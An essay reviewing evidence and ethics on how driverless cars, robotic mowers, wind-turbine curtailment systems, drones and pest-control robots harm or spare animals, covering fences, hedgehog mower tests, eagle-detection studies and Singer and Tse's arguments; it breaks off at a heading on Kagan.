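American road-safety campaigns advise drivers to brake firmly and stay in their lane when a deer appears, even if that means hitting it. This advice makes sense when swerving is more likely to kill someone than the collision is. By the figures Huijser and colleagues use, a deer collision has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and a moose collision has a 40 in 10,000 chance. A swerve with a 10 in 10,000 chance of killing someone would be more dangerous than hitting a deer but safer than hitting a moose. So the advice is wrong for moose whenever the driver has somewhere reasonably safe to steer.

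The case against swerving is also weaker for motorcyclists. About 3% of motorcycle crashes with deer in Wisconsin were fatal, several times the rate for cars hitting moose, although swerving on a motorcycle is dangerous too.

Most importantly for automated cars, the advice assumes a startled human who has no time to check the next lane. An automated driving system with sensors on every side tracks the neighbouring lanes continuously. If it detects that the next lane is empty and the road is dry, staying in its own lane would kill the deer for almost no gain in human safety. It can also steer within its lane, since 85 centimetres is often enough to miss a hedgehog. It will follow whatever rule its engineers choose, whereas Huijser and Bell note that human drivers don't always make the right manoeuvre even when they know what it is.

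Berk reports that Mobileye, a driving-software firm, requires its cars to avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another. How much this rule protects animals depends on whether hitting a fox counts as a crash, and Berk does not say whether it does.

### What Waymo has said about large and small animals

David Margines of Waymo told Berk that the company's cars use avoidance manoeuvres for large animals, with priority to preventing human injury, but treat braking or swerving for small ones such as chipmunks as a possible danger in itself. Both parts of this policy are about human safety. Avoiding a moose also protects the passengers, so the car has good reason to do it even if its makers give the moose no weight. Hitting a chipmunk harms nobody in the car, so the car has reason to avoid it only if someone has given the chipmunk some weight. Margines's answer explains why a car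 should not brake hard for a chipmunk when a lorry is close behind, but leaves open what it should do on an empty street, where braking would delay the car by a few seconds and endanger nobody.

Berk also raises the harder cases of porcupines, foxes and animals that might be pets, but reports no answer from Waymo. A dog or a fox is usually too small to injure the people in a car, yet many people would want the car to brake for it.

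### Fences and crossings

Highway agencies can try to change how people drive, change how animals behave or separate animals from traffic. Separation has the best evidence behind it, though the Western Transportation Institute (2022), a research centre at Montana State University, lists only three such measures, compared with 15 aimed at drivers and 12 aimed at animal behaviour.

*How Effective Is Road Mitigation at Reducing Road-Kill* (Rytwinski, Soanes and colleagues, 2016) pooled 50 studies, which gave 99 estimates of how a measure changed the number of animals killed. Some studies compared the same road before and after the change, and others compared treated roads with untreated ones. The most reliable did both, which accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a fall in the deer population.

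On average, the measures reduced roadkill by about 40%. For large mammals, fences combined with crossings (underpasses or bridges for animals) reduced it by 83%, and roadside detection systems by 57%. Reflectors, which throw headlight beams towards the verge to frighten animals, reduced it by 1%. Reflectors are cheap, but animals get used to them. Manufacturers nonetheless often describe them as proven.

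Crossings without fences did not reduce deaths. Deaths rose by 23% on average, but that figure comes from only three studies. Animals apparently need a fence to lead them to the crossing.

Across all species, fences alone reduced deaths by 86%, while fences with crossings reduced them by 51%. Rytwinski and colleagues doubt that crossings make fences less effective. Fences averaged 11.4 kilometres in the fence-only studies and 4.0 kilometres in the combined studies. Nearly half of the combined estimates also came from comparing treated roads with untreated ones, which tends to understate the benefit because agencies treat the worst roads first. In the studies that had data on large mammals from before any work began, the stretches later treated had 9.0 deaths per kilometre per year, and the untreated stretches had 5.9.

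Other biases make fences look better than they are. Animals can walk around the end of a fence and die there. Studies that counted these deaths found a 46% reduction, compared with 59% in studies that did not. The researchers also found signs that journals prefer to publish successes. 90% of the studies covered mammals, mostly large ones. Fences with crossings worked less well for small mammals, reptiles and amphibians, which are also the animals a car is least likely to detect.

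Later work supports long fences in particular. In a 2022 report, Huijser and colleagues expect a well-built fence to reduce collisions with large mammals by at least 80% if it covers five kilometres of road or more. But they advise against building fences without crossings, because a fence that keeps deer off the road also cuts them off from food, mates and winter range. In Norway, more than 13,000 moose and deer died on roads and railways in a single year, according to NewsinEnglish.no's *Train- and car collisions with wildlife keep rising*, yet most two-lane roads have no fence, partly because of the cost and partly to keep migration routes open.

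### Warnings, lighting and lower speeds

Most of the studies that Huijser and Bell reviewed found that standard yellow deer warning signs did not reduce collisions, probably because the signs stand along long stretches of road all year and drivers stop noticing them. Signs displayed only in the migration season reduced collisions by 9 to 50%. One study found a 34% reduction just after ordinary signs went up at newly identified danger spots. The Western Transportation Institute reports reductions of 57 to 68% from road lighting.

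A roadside detection system switches on a warning sign only when its sensors detect a large animal near the road. Reported reductions in collisions range from 33 to 97%, depending on the quality of the sensors and how drivers respond. Drivers slowed by less than 5 km/h in some trials and by up to 22 km/h in others, especially when the sign also showed a lower speed limit. Huijser and Bell still call these systems experimental, because many projects have failed for technical, financial or maintenance reasons. They add that a driver who brakes suddenly for the sign may be hit from behind, so the systems may not suit busy roads.

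A car that received the sensors' signal directly could slow down gently, long before its own cameras detected the deer. However, the Western Transportation Institute lists the effect of in-vehicle warning systems as unknown.

The physics gives a strong reason to drive more slowly, but there is little evidence on whether speed limits help. Rytwinski and colleagues found too few studies to test them. Huijser and Bell cite Riginos and colleagues, who found that a reduced limit was ineffective at lessening the effects of roads on hoofed animals. A posted limit only helps if drivers obey it, so this finding does not show that slower driving is useless.

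In Wisconsin, collisions with large mammals are concentrated between 4 and 7 am and between 5 and 10 pm. According to MoneyGeek, University of Washington researchers analyzed more than a million collisions and estimated that permanent daylight saving time would prevent 36,550 deer deaths and 33 human deaths a year by moving more evening traffic into daylight. A taxi company could get some of the same benefit by slowing its cars on rural roads at dusk.

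Automation may change the danger in other ways. Tran and colleagues note that electric vehicles are a problem for animals that rely on hearing to avoid traffic. But an automated car would not deliberately aim for snakes and other small reptiles, as some human drivers do, according to research that Huijser and Bell cite.

### The price of a collision

Highway agencies decide where to build a fence partly by putting a price on the collisions it would prevent. The 2022 figures from Huijser and colleagues, in 2020 dollars, are averages over all collisions, including the many in which nobody is hurt. (An elk here is the large North American deer, not the moose that Europeans call an elk.)

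| Cost per collision | Deer | Elk | Moose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle repair | $4,418 | $7,666 | $9,435 |
| Human injuries | $6,116 | $14,579 | $26,811 |
| Human deaths | $3,480 | $23,200 | $46,400 |
| Passive-use value | $5,075 | $27,751 | $27,751 |
| Total | $19,089 | $73,196 | $110,397 |

The figure for human deaths is the chance of a death multiplied by the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a society will spend to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation set that value at $11.6 million. For deer, the chance is 0.0003, so the figure is $3,480. The injury figure is calculated similarly, with minor injuries valued lower than disabling ones. Passive-use value is what people would pay for a species to exist and survive for future generations, even if they never hunt or photograph it.

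In 2009 the same group estimated the cost of a deer collision at $6,617, an elk collision at $17,483 and a moose collision at $30,760. For deer and elk, the largest part of the increase since then is passive-use value, which the 2009 estimates left out. For moose, it is the cost of human deaths, which rose from $13,366 to $46,400 because the researchers more than tripled the value they used for a statistical life, from $3.3 million. Repairing a car after hitting a deer also became 68% more expensive, probably because newer cars are larger and have more airbags, electronics and sensors. Repairing a driverless taxi with several lidars would presumably cost even more.

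These prices are approximate. The researchers seem to have swapped the costs per injury for elk and moose. Correcting this would raise the moose total by about $2,300 and lower the elk total by about $1,200. The researchers also had no passive-use value for moose, so they used the one for elk, which comes from studies of protected areas.

The human death rate in deer collisions matters more. If each of the estimated 2.1 million deer collisions a year had a 0.0003 chance of killing someone, about 630 people would die, three times the actual number killed in collisions with all animals. The mismatch probably arises because the rate comes from recorded collisions, and many minor ones are never recorded. An agency can consistently apply these prices to police records, but applying them to a more complete count, such as carcasses collected from the road, will overstate the harm to people.

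### When a fence pays for itself

A fence breaks even when the collisions it prevents would have cost as much as the fence does. The number of collisions per kilometre a year at which this happens is the fence's yearly cost per kilometre, divided by the product of the cost of one collision and the share of collisions the fence prevents. Huijser and colleagues considered a fence buried deep enough to stop digging, with an underpass every two kilometres and earth ramps that let trapped animals escape. Over 75 years, with future costs and benefits discounted at 3% a year, this combination costs $25,388 per kilometre a year. They assumed it prevents 86% of collisions.

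For deer, the fence pays for itself at about 1.5 collisions per kilometre a year ($25,388 ÷ (0.86 × $19,089)). The threshold is 0.4 for elk and 0.27 for moose, or roughly one moose every four years. A fence without crossings would pay for itself at 0.45 deer collisions, but that figure excludes the harm of cutting a population in two. The discount rate matters because most of the cost comes at the start and the benefits are spread over decades. At 7%, the threshold for deer rises to 2.6.

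In 2009 the threshold for a similar fence was 3.2 deer collisions per kilometre. The Indiana Toll Road had 2.9 in 2005, so it would have fallen just short of the 2009 threshold but easily met the 2022 one, which was lower because the cost of hitting a deer had risen.

A fence can also be worthwhile on some stretches of a road with a low average collision rate. Montana's Highway 83 averaged only 1.2 deer collisions per kilometre, well below the 2009 threshold, yet a fence with underpasses would have paid for itself on 27% of the road.

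Better automated driving would weaken the case for fences. If cars avoided half of their collisions with deer, a road with two collisions per kilometre would have one, which is below the threshold. Smaller animals might then be worse off, because the fence would also have kept them off the road and the cars may not detect them.

### Whose loss the sums count

These prices count only losses to people. In the 2009 figures, a deer's death itself added only $116 for the lost chance to hunt it and $50 to remove the carcass. Neher (2024) criticises earlier studies for counting such direct uses but not passive-use value. Including that value makes a deer's death count for much more, but still only as a loss to the people who care about deer.

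The results closely follow people's interest in each species. The 2022 report gives a grizzly bear a passive-use value of $4.2 million, based on a proposal to reintroduce bears to part of the Rocky Mountains. That is more than 800 times the value of a deer, though a bear presumably doesn't suffer 800 times as much when a car hits it. The researchers had no figure for cattle, feral horses or donkeys, so they entered a question mark, which counts as zero in the total.

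Dividing the value of a statistical life by a deer's passive-use value gives a ratio of about 2,300 to one. This ratio is a poor guide to how much weight a machine should give an animal, because the deer's value measures what people would pay to keep deer around and includes nothing for what the deer loses. The model assigns no value to hedgehogs, toads or cats, and hitting one rarely damages a car, so the calculation would never justify a fence to protect them, however many die on a road.

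## Mowers, farm machines, wind turbines, drones and pest-control robots

A robotic mower can stop for a hedgehog without endangering anyone, whereas sparing a small animal on a road can put people at risk. One common model moves at 38 centimetres a second and needs about 26 centimetres to stop, assuming half a second to react and gentle braking. Sparing the animal only means leaving some grass uncut or fitting a better sensor. Stopping a farm mower or wind turbine costs more. A robot built to kill one species also has to avoid killing others.

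### Hedgehogs and robotic mowers

Hedgehogs feed on lawns at night, when some owners run their mowers. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021) drove 18 mower models into dead hedgehogs from Danish rescue centres. They tested each model on four weight classes, from dependent young under 200 grams to large adults, in three positions, for a total of 216 tests.

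Every mower that reacted to a hedgehog carcass had to touch it first, including models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. No model detected young hedgehogs under 200 grams, though some passed over them without visible damage because the bodies lay below the blades. With larger hedgehogs, some mowers nudged the carcass and turned away. Others drove over it, causing injuries that ranged from small punctures to disembowelment and, in one case, partial decapitation. The researchers consider even the punctures potentially fatal because untreated wounds can become infected.

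Mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass, did less damage than mowers with fixed blades. Skid plates and front-wheel drive were also linked to fewer injuries. But the analysis treated 12 runs of the same mower as 12 independent pieces of evidence, which makes differences between designs look more certain than they are. *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023) allowed for differences between models in a second round of tests and found little evidence that any technical feature mattered. Only two of the 19 mowers in that round had fixed blades, so pivoting blades may still be safer.

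The second round used carcasses of 250 to 600 grams, the size of young hedgehogs that have recently left their mothers. One mower turned away without touching the carcass, but drove over it when the team repeated the test. The team suspects that the mower had detected a larger object the first time, such as the camera. Injuries became more likely as the height of the carcass rose to about 7 centimetres, and less likely above that. Four of the models caused few injuries or none.

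The mower manufacturer Husqvarna hosted most of the second round at its headquarters and supplied machines, though several of its own models injured carcasses. None of the 19 mowers had a camera, so the results are a poor guide to newer mowers that use cameras to recognise animals.

In *Facing Danger*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested how 50 live hedgehogs reacted to an approaching mower with its blades removed. Each hedgehog faced the mower twice, and staff stopped it half a metre away, or a metre away for the first ten animals. The hedgehogs kept their starting posture, upright with the head tucked in, in 43 of the 100 trials. They ran away in 15 trials and curled up in only one.

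This differs from what some authorities tell the public. Stadt Aachen's *Igelschutz* (2026), a notice from the German city of Aachen, says that hedgehogs stop and roll up when in danger. The notice is right that most hedgehogs don't run, which is the most important point for a mower designer. Some of the tested animals might have curled up or fled if the mower had come closer. Most were also hand-raised juveniles that had probably never met a mower. The hedgehogs were more cautious in the second trial, so they may learn from a harmless first encounter.

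Nobody knows how many hedgehogs mowers injure in real gardens. Berger (2023), in *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*, used a Facebook group to collect reports of 370 hedgehogs with cuts, mostly from small rescue centres. Carers or vets put down 115, another 60 died in care, 120 survived, and the fate of the other 75 was unknown. At least 60% of the 370 had wounds more than 12 hours old when found.

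String trimmers also cut hedgehogs, so these cases cannot all be attributed to robots. Berger compared injuries by day of the week because German noise rules forbid other powered garden tools on Sundays but allow quiet robotic mowers. If the other tools caused most of the injuries, fresh wounds should be rarer on Sundays. They were not, which is some evidence that robots were the cause. But the differences between days were small enough to be due to chance, and people may find more injured animals on Sundays because they are at home.

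### A crash test for mowers

Rasmussen and colleagues used their results to design a standard safety test with two dummy hedgehogs. One represents a juvenile under 400 grams and 7 centimetres high, and the other an adult over 600 grams and at least 10 centimetres high. A mower drives at each dummy 60 times on a coconut mat, 20 times in each of three positions. It gets a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if it avoids the dummy, nudges it or at worst flips it over in all 120 trials. A mower that drives over a dummy without injuring it does not get the label, and one that injures a dummy even once fails the test.

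The researchers used simulations to choose the number of trials. Estimates of a mower's injury rate became much more precise up to about 50 trials and improved only slowly after that. Even in 120 trials, a mower that injures one hedgehog in 100 has about a 30% chance of injuring none. If 100,000 such mowers each met one hedgehog a year, they would injure about 1,000 hedgehogs annually.

The test also leaves out dependent young under 200 grams, which no mower in the first study detected, and it has no dummy for toads or lizards. A label would still help buyers choose, because the models differed greatly in the experiments. The team wants European standards bodies to adopt the test once further work confirms that the dummies give the same results as real carcasses.

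### Night bans in Germany, and Bern's objection

A simpler protection is to run the mower only when hedgehogs are not about. Rasmussen and colleagues advise owners to mow only in daylight and to check the lawn first. Several German authorities have banned robot mowers from running at night. Freiburg's ban took effect on 28 July 2026, according to Stadt Freiburg's *Nächtliches Fahrverbot von Mährobotern*. The district of Kassel announced a ban the same month and was not the first in the state of Hesse to do so, according to ntv's *Schutz für Igel* (2026).

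Aachen and the surrounding region followed on 1 September. Their ban covers every mower that works by itself and runs from half an hour before sunset until half an hour after sunrise, which still leaves about 15 hours a day for mowing in midsummer. The city argues that existing detection systems do not recognise hedgehogs reliably enough, and also wants to protect amphibians, reptiles and invertebrates. Most of the injured hedgehogs in Berger's collection were found in May and June, so the first useful evidence on whether the ban works should come in 2027.

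The government of the Swiss canton of Bern opposes a similar ban. According to Tierwelt's *Mähroboter und Igel* (2026), it points out that injuring or killing a hedgehog is already an offence, and that authorities lack the staff to enforce a curfew. It would also rather punish actual harm to an animal than behaviour that might cause it. The cantonal parliament has not yet decided.

Bern's argument about staff is serious, but a ban on night mowing is probably easier to enforce than a ban on injuring hedgehogs. A neighbour can see or hear a mower running at midnight, while an injured hedgehog usually crawls away, and whoever finds it the next day cannot tell which garden it came from. The government also believes that the loss of natural gardens harms hedgehogs more than mowers do. If so, the canton needs to protect gardens as well, but the curfew would still inconvenience owners very little.

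The Brandenburg town of Beeskow has no restriction on robotic mowing because nobody is sure which authority may impose one, according to MOZ's *Tierschutz in Brandenburg*. PUBLICUS's *Das Aus für Rasenmähroboter* (2026), a German legal article, argues that existing law already forbids robotic mowing by day as well as by night.

### Fawns and nests in hay meadows

Farm mowers are wider and faster than garden robots and work in grass tall enough to hide an animal. For its first few weeks, a roe deer fawn responds to danger by lying still. This works against a fox, but it keeps the fawn in the path of a mower whose driver cannot see it. In central Europe the first hay cut falls in May and June, when many fawns are that age. Mowing is often said to kill about 100,000 fawns a year in Germany, but this is a rough estimate that isn't based on a count.

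Grass hides a fawn from a sensor on the mower, so volunteers search from above with a thermal camera on a drone. They usually fly at dawn, while the ground is still cool enough for the fawn to stand out. If the camera's image is 640 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees, each pixel spans about 7 centimetres from a height of 50 metres, so a curled-up fawn is roughly six pixels long. From 100 metres it is only three. Flying higher covers the field faster but misses more fawns. When the pilot finds a fawn, a helper carries it to the edge of the field and keeps it there until the farmer has finished mowing.

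Most of the cost of finding fawns by drone is people's time. Suppose a €6,000 drone lasts five years, and a team of three spends three hours with it on each of 30 mornings a year, finding two fawns a morning. The drone then costs €20 per fawn, and each fawn takes four and a half person-hours to find. At €15 an hour, the total is just under €90 per fawn. A team that found one fawn every second morning would pay four times as much, or about €350. The cost per fawn saved is higher, because some of the fawns found would have moved or survived the mowing anyway. Germany's agriculture ministry has helped groups buy such drones since 2021.

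Ground-nesting birds are harder to help, because a volunteer can carry a fawn away but can't move a clutch of eggs that the parents are still incubating. The farmer has to leave an uncut patch around the nest. A patch ten metres square takes up 1% of a hectare, so the lost hay is worth little, though foxes and crows may learn to search these patches.

Driverless tractors would have no one aboard to notice an animal in time to avoid it, as drivers sometimes do. But they could also make it easier to spare animals, because a drone could send the position of each fawn or nest straight to the tractor, which could then mow around it without anyone marking the spot on foot.

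### Stopping a turbine for an eagle

At wind farms, eagles fly into the path of the turbine blades. The tips of large blades travel at well over 200 km/h, and a bird looking down for prey may not notice them. *Eagles enter rotor‐swept zones of wind turbines* (2021) notes that some turbines are especially dangerous to wildlife because of where they stand, even though they are identical to their neighbours. Operators can shut those turbines down in the riskiest seasons or weather, or use informed curtailment, which stops a turbine only when an animal is close and likely to hit it.

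IdentiFlight, a commercial system, automates the decision. Wide-angle cameras on a tower detect moving objects in the sky. A pair of movable cameras then zooms in on each object to measure its distance, and software classifies it. If the object is classified as an eagle and its position and course bring it too close to a turbine, the system signals that turbine to slow down. The blades turn edge-on to the wind and lose speed over tens of seconds. An eagle flying at 15 metres per second covers 450 metres in 30 seconds, so the system has to identify it from well beyond that distance.

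In *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*, Duerr, Parsons and colleagues (2023) studied such a system for a year at a Californian wind farm. They kept the turbines running when the system ordered them to stop, so that they could study its decisions. The system correctly identified 77% of eagles and 85% of other objects. But it issued 5,439 orders for other objects and only 850 for eagles, so 86% of the orders were mistakes.

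A mistaken stop costs little. If each order stops one turbine for three minutes, and the turbine would otherwise have produced one megawatt, all 6,289 orders would reduce output by 314 megawatt-hours a year, worth about $12,600 at $40 per megawatt-hour. That is less than 4% of one such turbine's annual output. Some of the mistaken stops would spare other birds, such as ravens. The 23% of eagles that the software misidentified are the more serious problem, although it may have identified some of them too late to matter or classed them as other birds that also triggered a stop.

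The cameras probably cost more than the electricity lost when turbines pause. BirdGuides' *Smart cameras that pause wind turbines reduce eagle deaths* gives an installation fee of £110,000 and annual maintenance of about £6,000. If those prices apply to each camera tower, a wind farm with 20 towers would pay £4.6 million over 20 years, or £230,000 a year. Whether that is good value depends on how many eagles the cameras save, which researchers have argued about since 2021.

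### The argument over 82%

*Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Roleck and colleagues, 2021) compared eagle deaths at the Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming before and after the cameras began stopping turbines. It made the same comparison at a control wind farm 15 kilometres away that had no such system.

Deaths fell by 63% at Top of the World, which had the cameras, and rose by 113% at the control wind farm. If deaths at Top of the World would also have risen by 113% without the cameras, the actual number was about 17% (0.37 ÷ 2.13) of what it would have been. That is a reduction of about 83%, close to the 82% that the team reported, with an uncertainty range of 75 to 89%. The 82% figure therefore depends heavily on the rise at the control wind farm.

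Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, objected to that step, arguing that McClure's team had no evidence that the rise at the control site would also have occurred at the treated site, and that the size of the rise depended on an arbitrary cutoff date between "before" and "after". They also criticised the team for comparing a four-year average with a single later year, drawing a causal conclusion from one treated site, and leaving out 7 of 42 reported eagle deaths without a clear reason. Their corrected estimate was a 50% reduction, with a range from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase.

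The objection about a single year is strong because eagle deaths are few and vary by chance. If a wind farm kills five eagles a year on average, it will kill two or fewer in about one year in eight even if nothing changes. Anyone who installed cameras just before such a year would record a fall of at least 60% from the average.

McClure's team replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2023) that they had fixed the dividing date in advance, and that the reanalysis supported the cameras once it used that date and the data from the control site. Fixing the date in advance answers the suspicion that they picked a convenient one, but it does not show that eagle numbers at two sites 15 kilometres apart rise and fall together.

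The team's updated analysis, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment*, is better evidence than either side's first calculation. It added later data, left out the period when the system was only partly running, and compared underlying death rates instead of yearly counts. It estimated an 85% reduction in deaths, with a range of 12 to 100%, and a 97% probability that deaths had fallen relative to the control site. The cameras therefore probably work at this wind farm, but the range is too wide to show how well they work or what price they would justify.

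The updated estimate for the treated site alone is 2.85 fewer deaths a year, or about £81,000 per eagle saved at the hypothetical annual cost of £230,000. When the treated site is compared with the control site, the estimate rises to 4.91 fewer deaths a year, and the cost per eagle falls to about £47,000. An operator may pay this partly out of self-interest, since Huso and Dalthorp note that energy companies risk prosecution if their turbines kill protected species. Both sides agree that the method needs testing at other sites.

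### Drones and delivery robots

Small drones rarely kill animals directly. They can frighten an animal into fleeing, leaving its young or using energy it needs. How much they disturb it depends on the species and on the drone's height and direction of approach. In France, Vas and colleagues flew a small quadcopter towards mallards, flamingos and greenshanks 204 times. In about 80% of the flights, the drone came within four metres of the birds without any visible reaction. Birds reacted most when it approached from directly above, perhaps because a bird of prey attacks that way.

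But an animal that stays still may be stressed. Ditmer and colleagues flew drones over Minnesota black bears fitted with heart monitors. The bears seldom moved away, yet one bear's heart rate rose by 123 beats a minute. Recording only whether the bears fled would have missed most of the effect.

A crash can do far more damage than an overflight. In 2021 a drone crashed in a nesting colony of elegant terns at the Bolsa Chica reserve in California, and the adults abandoned around 1,500 eggs. Birds also attack drones. The delivery company Wing suspended flights in part of Canberra the same year after ravens attacked its drones during the nesting season.

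Flying higher takes little extra energy. Lifting a five-kilogram drone another 30 metres takes about 0.4 watt-hours, or perhaps one watt-hour after losses in the motors. But aviation rules limit how high a drone may fly, and a delivery drone has to come down at the customer's address. Avoiding known colonies in the breeding season would therefore probably do more good than flying slightly higher everywhere.

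Research on ordinary commercial drones is thin. Of the 45 papers that Tran and colleagues reviewed, 15 concerned flying machines and nine concerned robots that share pavements with people. They excluded work on wildlife-monitoring drones, the area where researchers have studied disturbance most closely. That work is useful, but it probably understates how much commercial drones disturb animals, because biologists counting birds try not to disturb them, which is not a courier's priority.

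Delivery robots on pavements move at about walking pace, so they are unlikely to injure a dog badly. They may still frighten dogs, and the few experiments that Tran and colleagues found include tests of how dogs respond to these robots. Guide dogs matter most, because a robot that blocks or distracts one also endangers its handler. Giving a guide dog more room protects both the dog and the handler.

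### The Felixer and the starfish robots

Some machines detect animals in order to kill them. The Australian ecologist John Read developed the Felixer to kill feral cats. It is a solar-powered device that stands beside a track and uses laser rangefinders at several heights to measure the shape and movement of whatever walks past. A kangaroo or a person is too tall to count as a cat, and a wombat's belly is too close to the ground. When the measurements match a cat's, the device squirts a dose of poisonous gel onto the animal's fur. The cat swallows the poison when it grooms itself.

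A Felixer's threshold for firing should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose killing a rare native animal is 20 times as bad as killing a cat is good. Firing then makes sense only if the odds that the animal is a cat are better than 20 to 1, a probability of just over 95%, so a Felixer should let some cats go. A wind turbine, by contrast, should stop for many birds that are not eagles, because a mistaken stop loses a few dollars of electricity and a missed eagle may die.

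A low error rate can still mean many dead native animals. If a Felixer fired at 80% of cats and only one in 500 other animals, in a place where 200 other animals pass for every cat, it would spray 80 cats and 40 other animals for every 100 cats that passed. Read and his colleagues found that the sensors seldom mistook native animals for cats in South Australia, but the rate will differ where the local animals are closer to a cat in size and gait. A user can check the error rate by first running the device without poison and looking through its photographs. Some native animals would survive a dose because they evolved alongside plants that contain the same poison, sodium fluoroacetate (1080).

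Moseby and colleagues, some of whom helped to develop the Felixer, ran 20 of the devices for six weeks in a fenced paddock of 26 square kilometres in South Australia, which reduced the cat population by about two-thirds. Without a fence, new cats would move in.

Older methods are less selective. *Measuring the Welfare Impact of Soft-Catch Leg-Hold Trapping for Feral Cats* (Surtees, Calver and Mawson, 2019) examined records of 431 other animals caught in traps set for cats at six sites in Western Australia over 18 years. Birds were the most likely to be seriously injured. Poison baits rely on differences in how animals eat. *Assessing Risks to Non-Target Species during Poison Baiting Programs for Feral Cats* describes baits with the poison sealed in a hard capsule. Many native animals spit the capsule out because they gnaw their food, while a cat is more likely to swallow it. A native animal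 that does swallow the capsule receives the poison. Traps and baits also leave no record of the animals they don't catch or poison, whereas a Felixer photographs the animals it doesn't target.

Engineers at Queensland University of Technology built an underwater robot, COTSbot, to kill crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef. These starfish eat coral and sometimes multiply until they strip whole reefs. Software trained on underwater photographs searches the camera images for starfish, and an arm then injects each one with bile salts. The developers reported recognition accuracy above 99% for the robot's successor, RangerBot. The same base-rate problem applies, since a reef contains far more coral and harmless animals than crown-of-thorns starfish. But a mistaken injection harms only one coral or animal at that spot, and a starfish stays put long enough for the robot to take a second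 look, whereas a Felixer has about a second before the cat is gone. COTSbot's designers also had it save doubtful images for a person to check.

### Killing individuals to protect a species

Supporters of the Felixer focus on the animals that cats eat. Surtees and colleagues note that scientists have linked feral cats to extinctions and declines around the world. Australian mammals evolved without cats, and some now survive only on islands or behind fences. Supporters argue that refusing to kill cats is also a choice that leads to deaths, because each cat kills hundreds of small animals, whose deaths are no gentler than the cat's.

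Opponents, including the ecologists Arian Wallach and Marc Bekoff, belong to a movement called compassionate conservation. Its first principle is to do no harm, and it holds that an individual animal matters whether or not its species is native or rare. A feral cat did not choose to live in Australia and needs meat to survive. Some people also believe that animals have rights that no benefit to a species can override.

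Part of the disagreement is about facts. If a feral cat kills 500 small animals a year, removing it saves at most 500 a year, and fewer if another cat takes over the territory or if hunger would have killed many of the prey anyway. These complications matter less when the aim is to keep the last few hundred bettongs alive, because even a brief fall in cat numbers may let the bettongs recover, but they could determine whether removal is justified when the aim is to reduce suffering. The case for removing cats is therefore much stronger around a small population of a threatened species than across the whole countryside.

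How an animal dies also matters. An animal poisoned with 1080 can take hours to die and may have convulsions, though scientists disagree about how much of this a cat consciously feels. RSPCA Australia does not consider 1080 humane. A skilled shooter can kill a cat almost instantly, but cannot guard a remote track every night for months. Makers of killing machines could partly answer this objection by finding a faster poison, which opponents who care mainly about suffering should support.

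People who defend killing crown-of-thorns starfish argue that outbreaks destroy coral on which many other species depend, and that human activity, such as fertiliser washing off farms, may make the outbreaks worse. They cannot argue that the starfish does not belong on the reef, because it is native there. A starfish has no brain and is much less likely than a cat to be sentient, so someone who thinks that only suffering counts could accept the starfish robot and reject the Felixer, even though both kill animals to protect others.

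A trapper who catches the wrong animal sees it and may change the site or the trap, whereas a Felixer can repeat the same mistake every night until someone collects its photographs. Other devices running the same software will share the fault. Checking the photographs regularly would catch such errors, but it would take up some of the labour that the machine was supposed to save.

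## Ethical theories that give animal harm a weight

People who argue over killing cats to save bettongs mostly agree that both animals matter but disagree about how much. The philosophers Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan each offer an answer that an engineer could turn into a weight for harm to animals. Singer counts equal suffering equally, whoever suffers it, while Kagan counts the same suffering for less in an animal of lower moral status.

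### Equal suffering, unequal lives

Singer's principle is equal consideration of similar interests. Singer and Tse argue in *AI ethics* (2022) that if a cut hurts a dog as much as a similar cut hurts a person, the two have similar interests in not being cut, and those interests deserve equal weight. Pain is bad because of how it feels, regardless of the sufferer's species.

The principle applies to interests, and it does not make all lives equally valuable. A person usually has plans for the years ahead, which death prevents them from carrying out, while a dog probably has few wishes about next year. Singer can therefore hold that killing a person is usually worse than killing a dog, but that a broken leg is equally bad for both if it hurts them equally.

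On a road, this means that how an animal dies matters a great deal. Singer and Tse point out that some injured animals drag themselves into the bushes and suffer for hours or days. They think a car that cannot avoid hitting an animal should kill it instantly rather than leave it to die slowly from its injuries. This advice is hard to apply because a car can rarely tell which injuries will be fatal. Braking late makes a slow death more likely but also gives the animal a better chance of surviving, so the advice makes sense only when the animal is certain to die either way.

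### Why driverless cars bring new responsibilities

Human drivers have always hit animals, and Singer and Tse argue that this was already an ethical problem before driverless cars, though people ignored it. Drivers could have slowed down or stayed off the roads at dusk, but most did neither. On their view, a carmaker could not excuse the harm driverless cars do to animals by saying that it merely continues an old one.

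They also argue that a car with better sensors and faster reactions could avoid many collisions that a human driver cannot, so it is "morally indefensible" for its makers not to use that ability when doing so would burden people little. They worry about delay too, because self-driving is probably the last form of driving there will be, and once people accept that such cars hit animals as often as human drivers do, that norm will be hard to change.

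This argument does not depend on equal consideration, because anyone who thinks a dog's suffering matters at all should accept that a company ought to prevent a lot of it when doing so costs very little. The disagreement is then about facts, such as how much a better sensor costs and how many animals it would save.

Singer and Tse's principle requires much more of self-driving cars when the animals are small and numerous. In Colombia and Cuba and on Christmas Island, tens or hundreds of millions of crabs cross roads during seasonal migrations, and a short drive can crush hundreds of them. Singer and Tse are less sure of sentience in crabs than in dogs, but they think so many crabs would die that a self-driving car should not drive over them, even where the law allows it. The Christmas Island authorities already close some roads during the migration.

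Singer and Tse do not ask the same for every frog and insect. If such animals are sentient, they write, the only truly ethical response in some areas might be not to drive there. But few people would buy a car that refused to take them where they wanted to go, so scrupulous manufacturers would lose customers to less scrupulous ones. Singer and Tse therefore advise the industry to start with animals that cars can easily identify. They base this advice on the market, not on how much a frog matters. Their argument for it would be much weaker if a regulator imposed the same rule on every manufacturer.

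### Kagan's hierarchy

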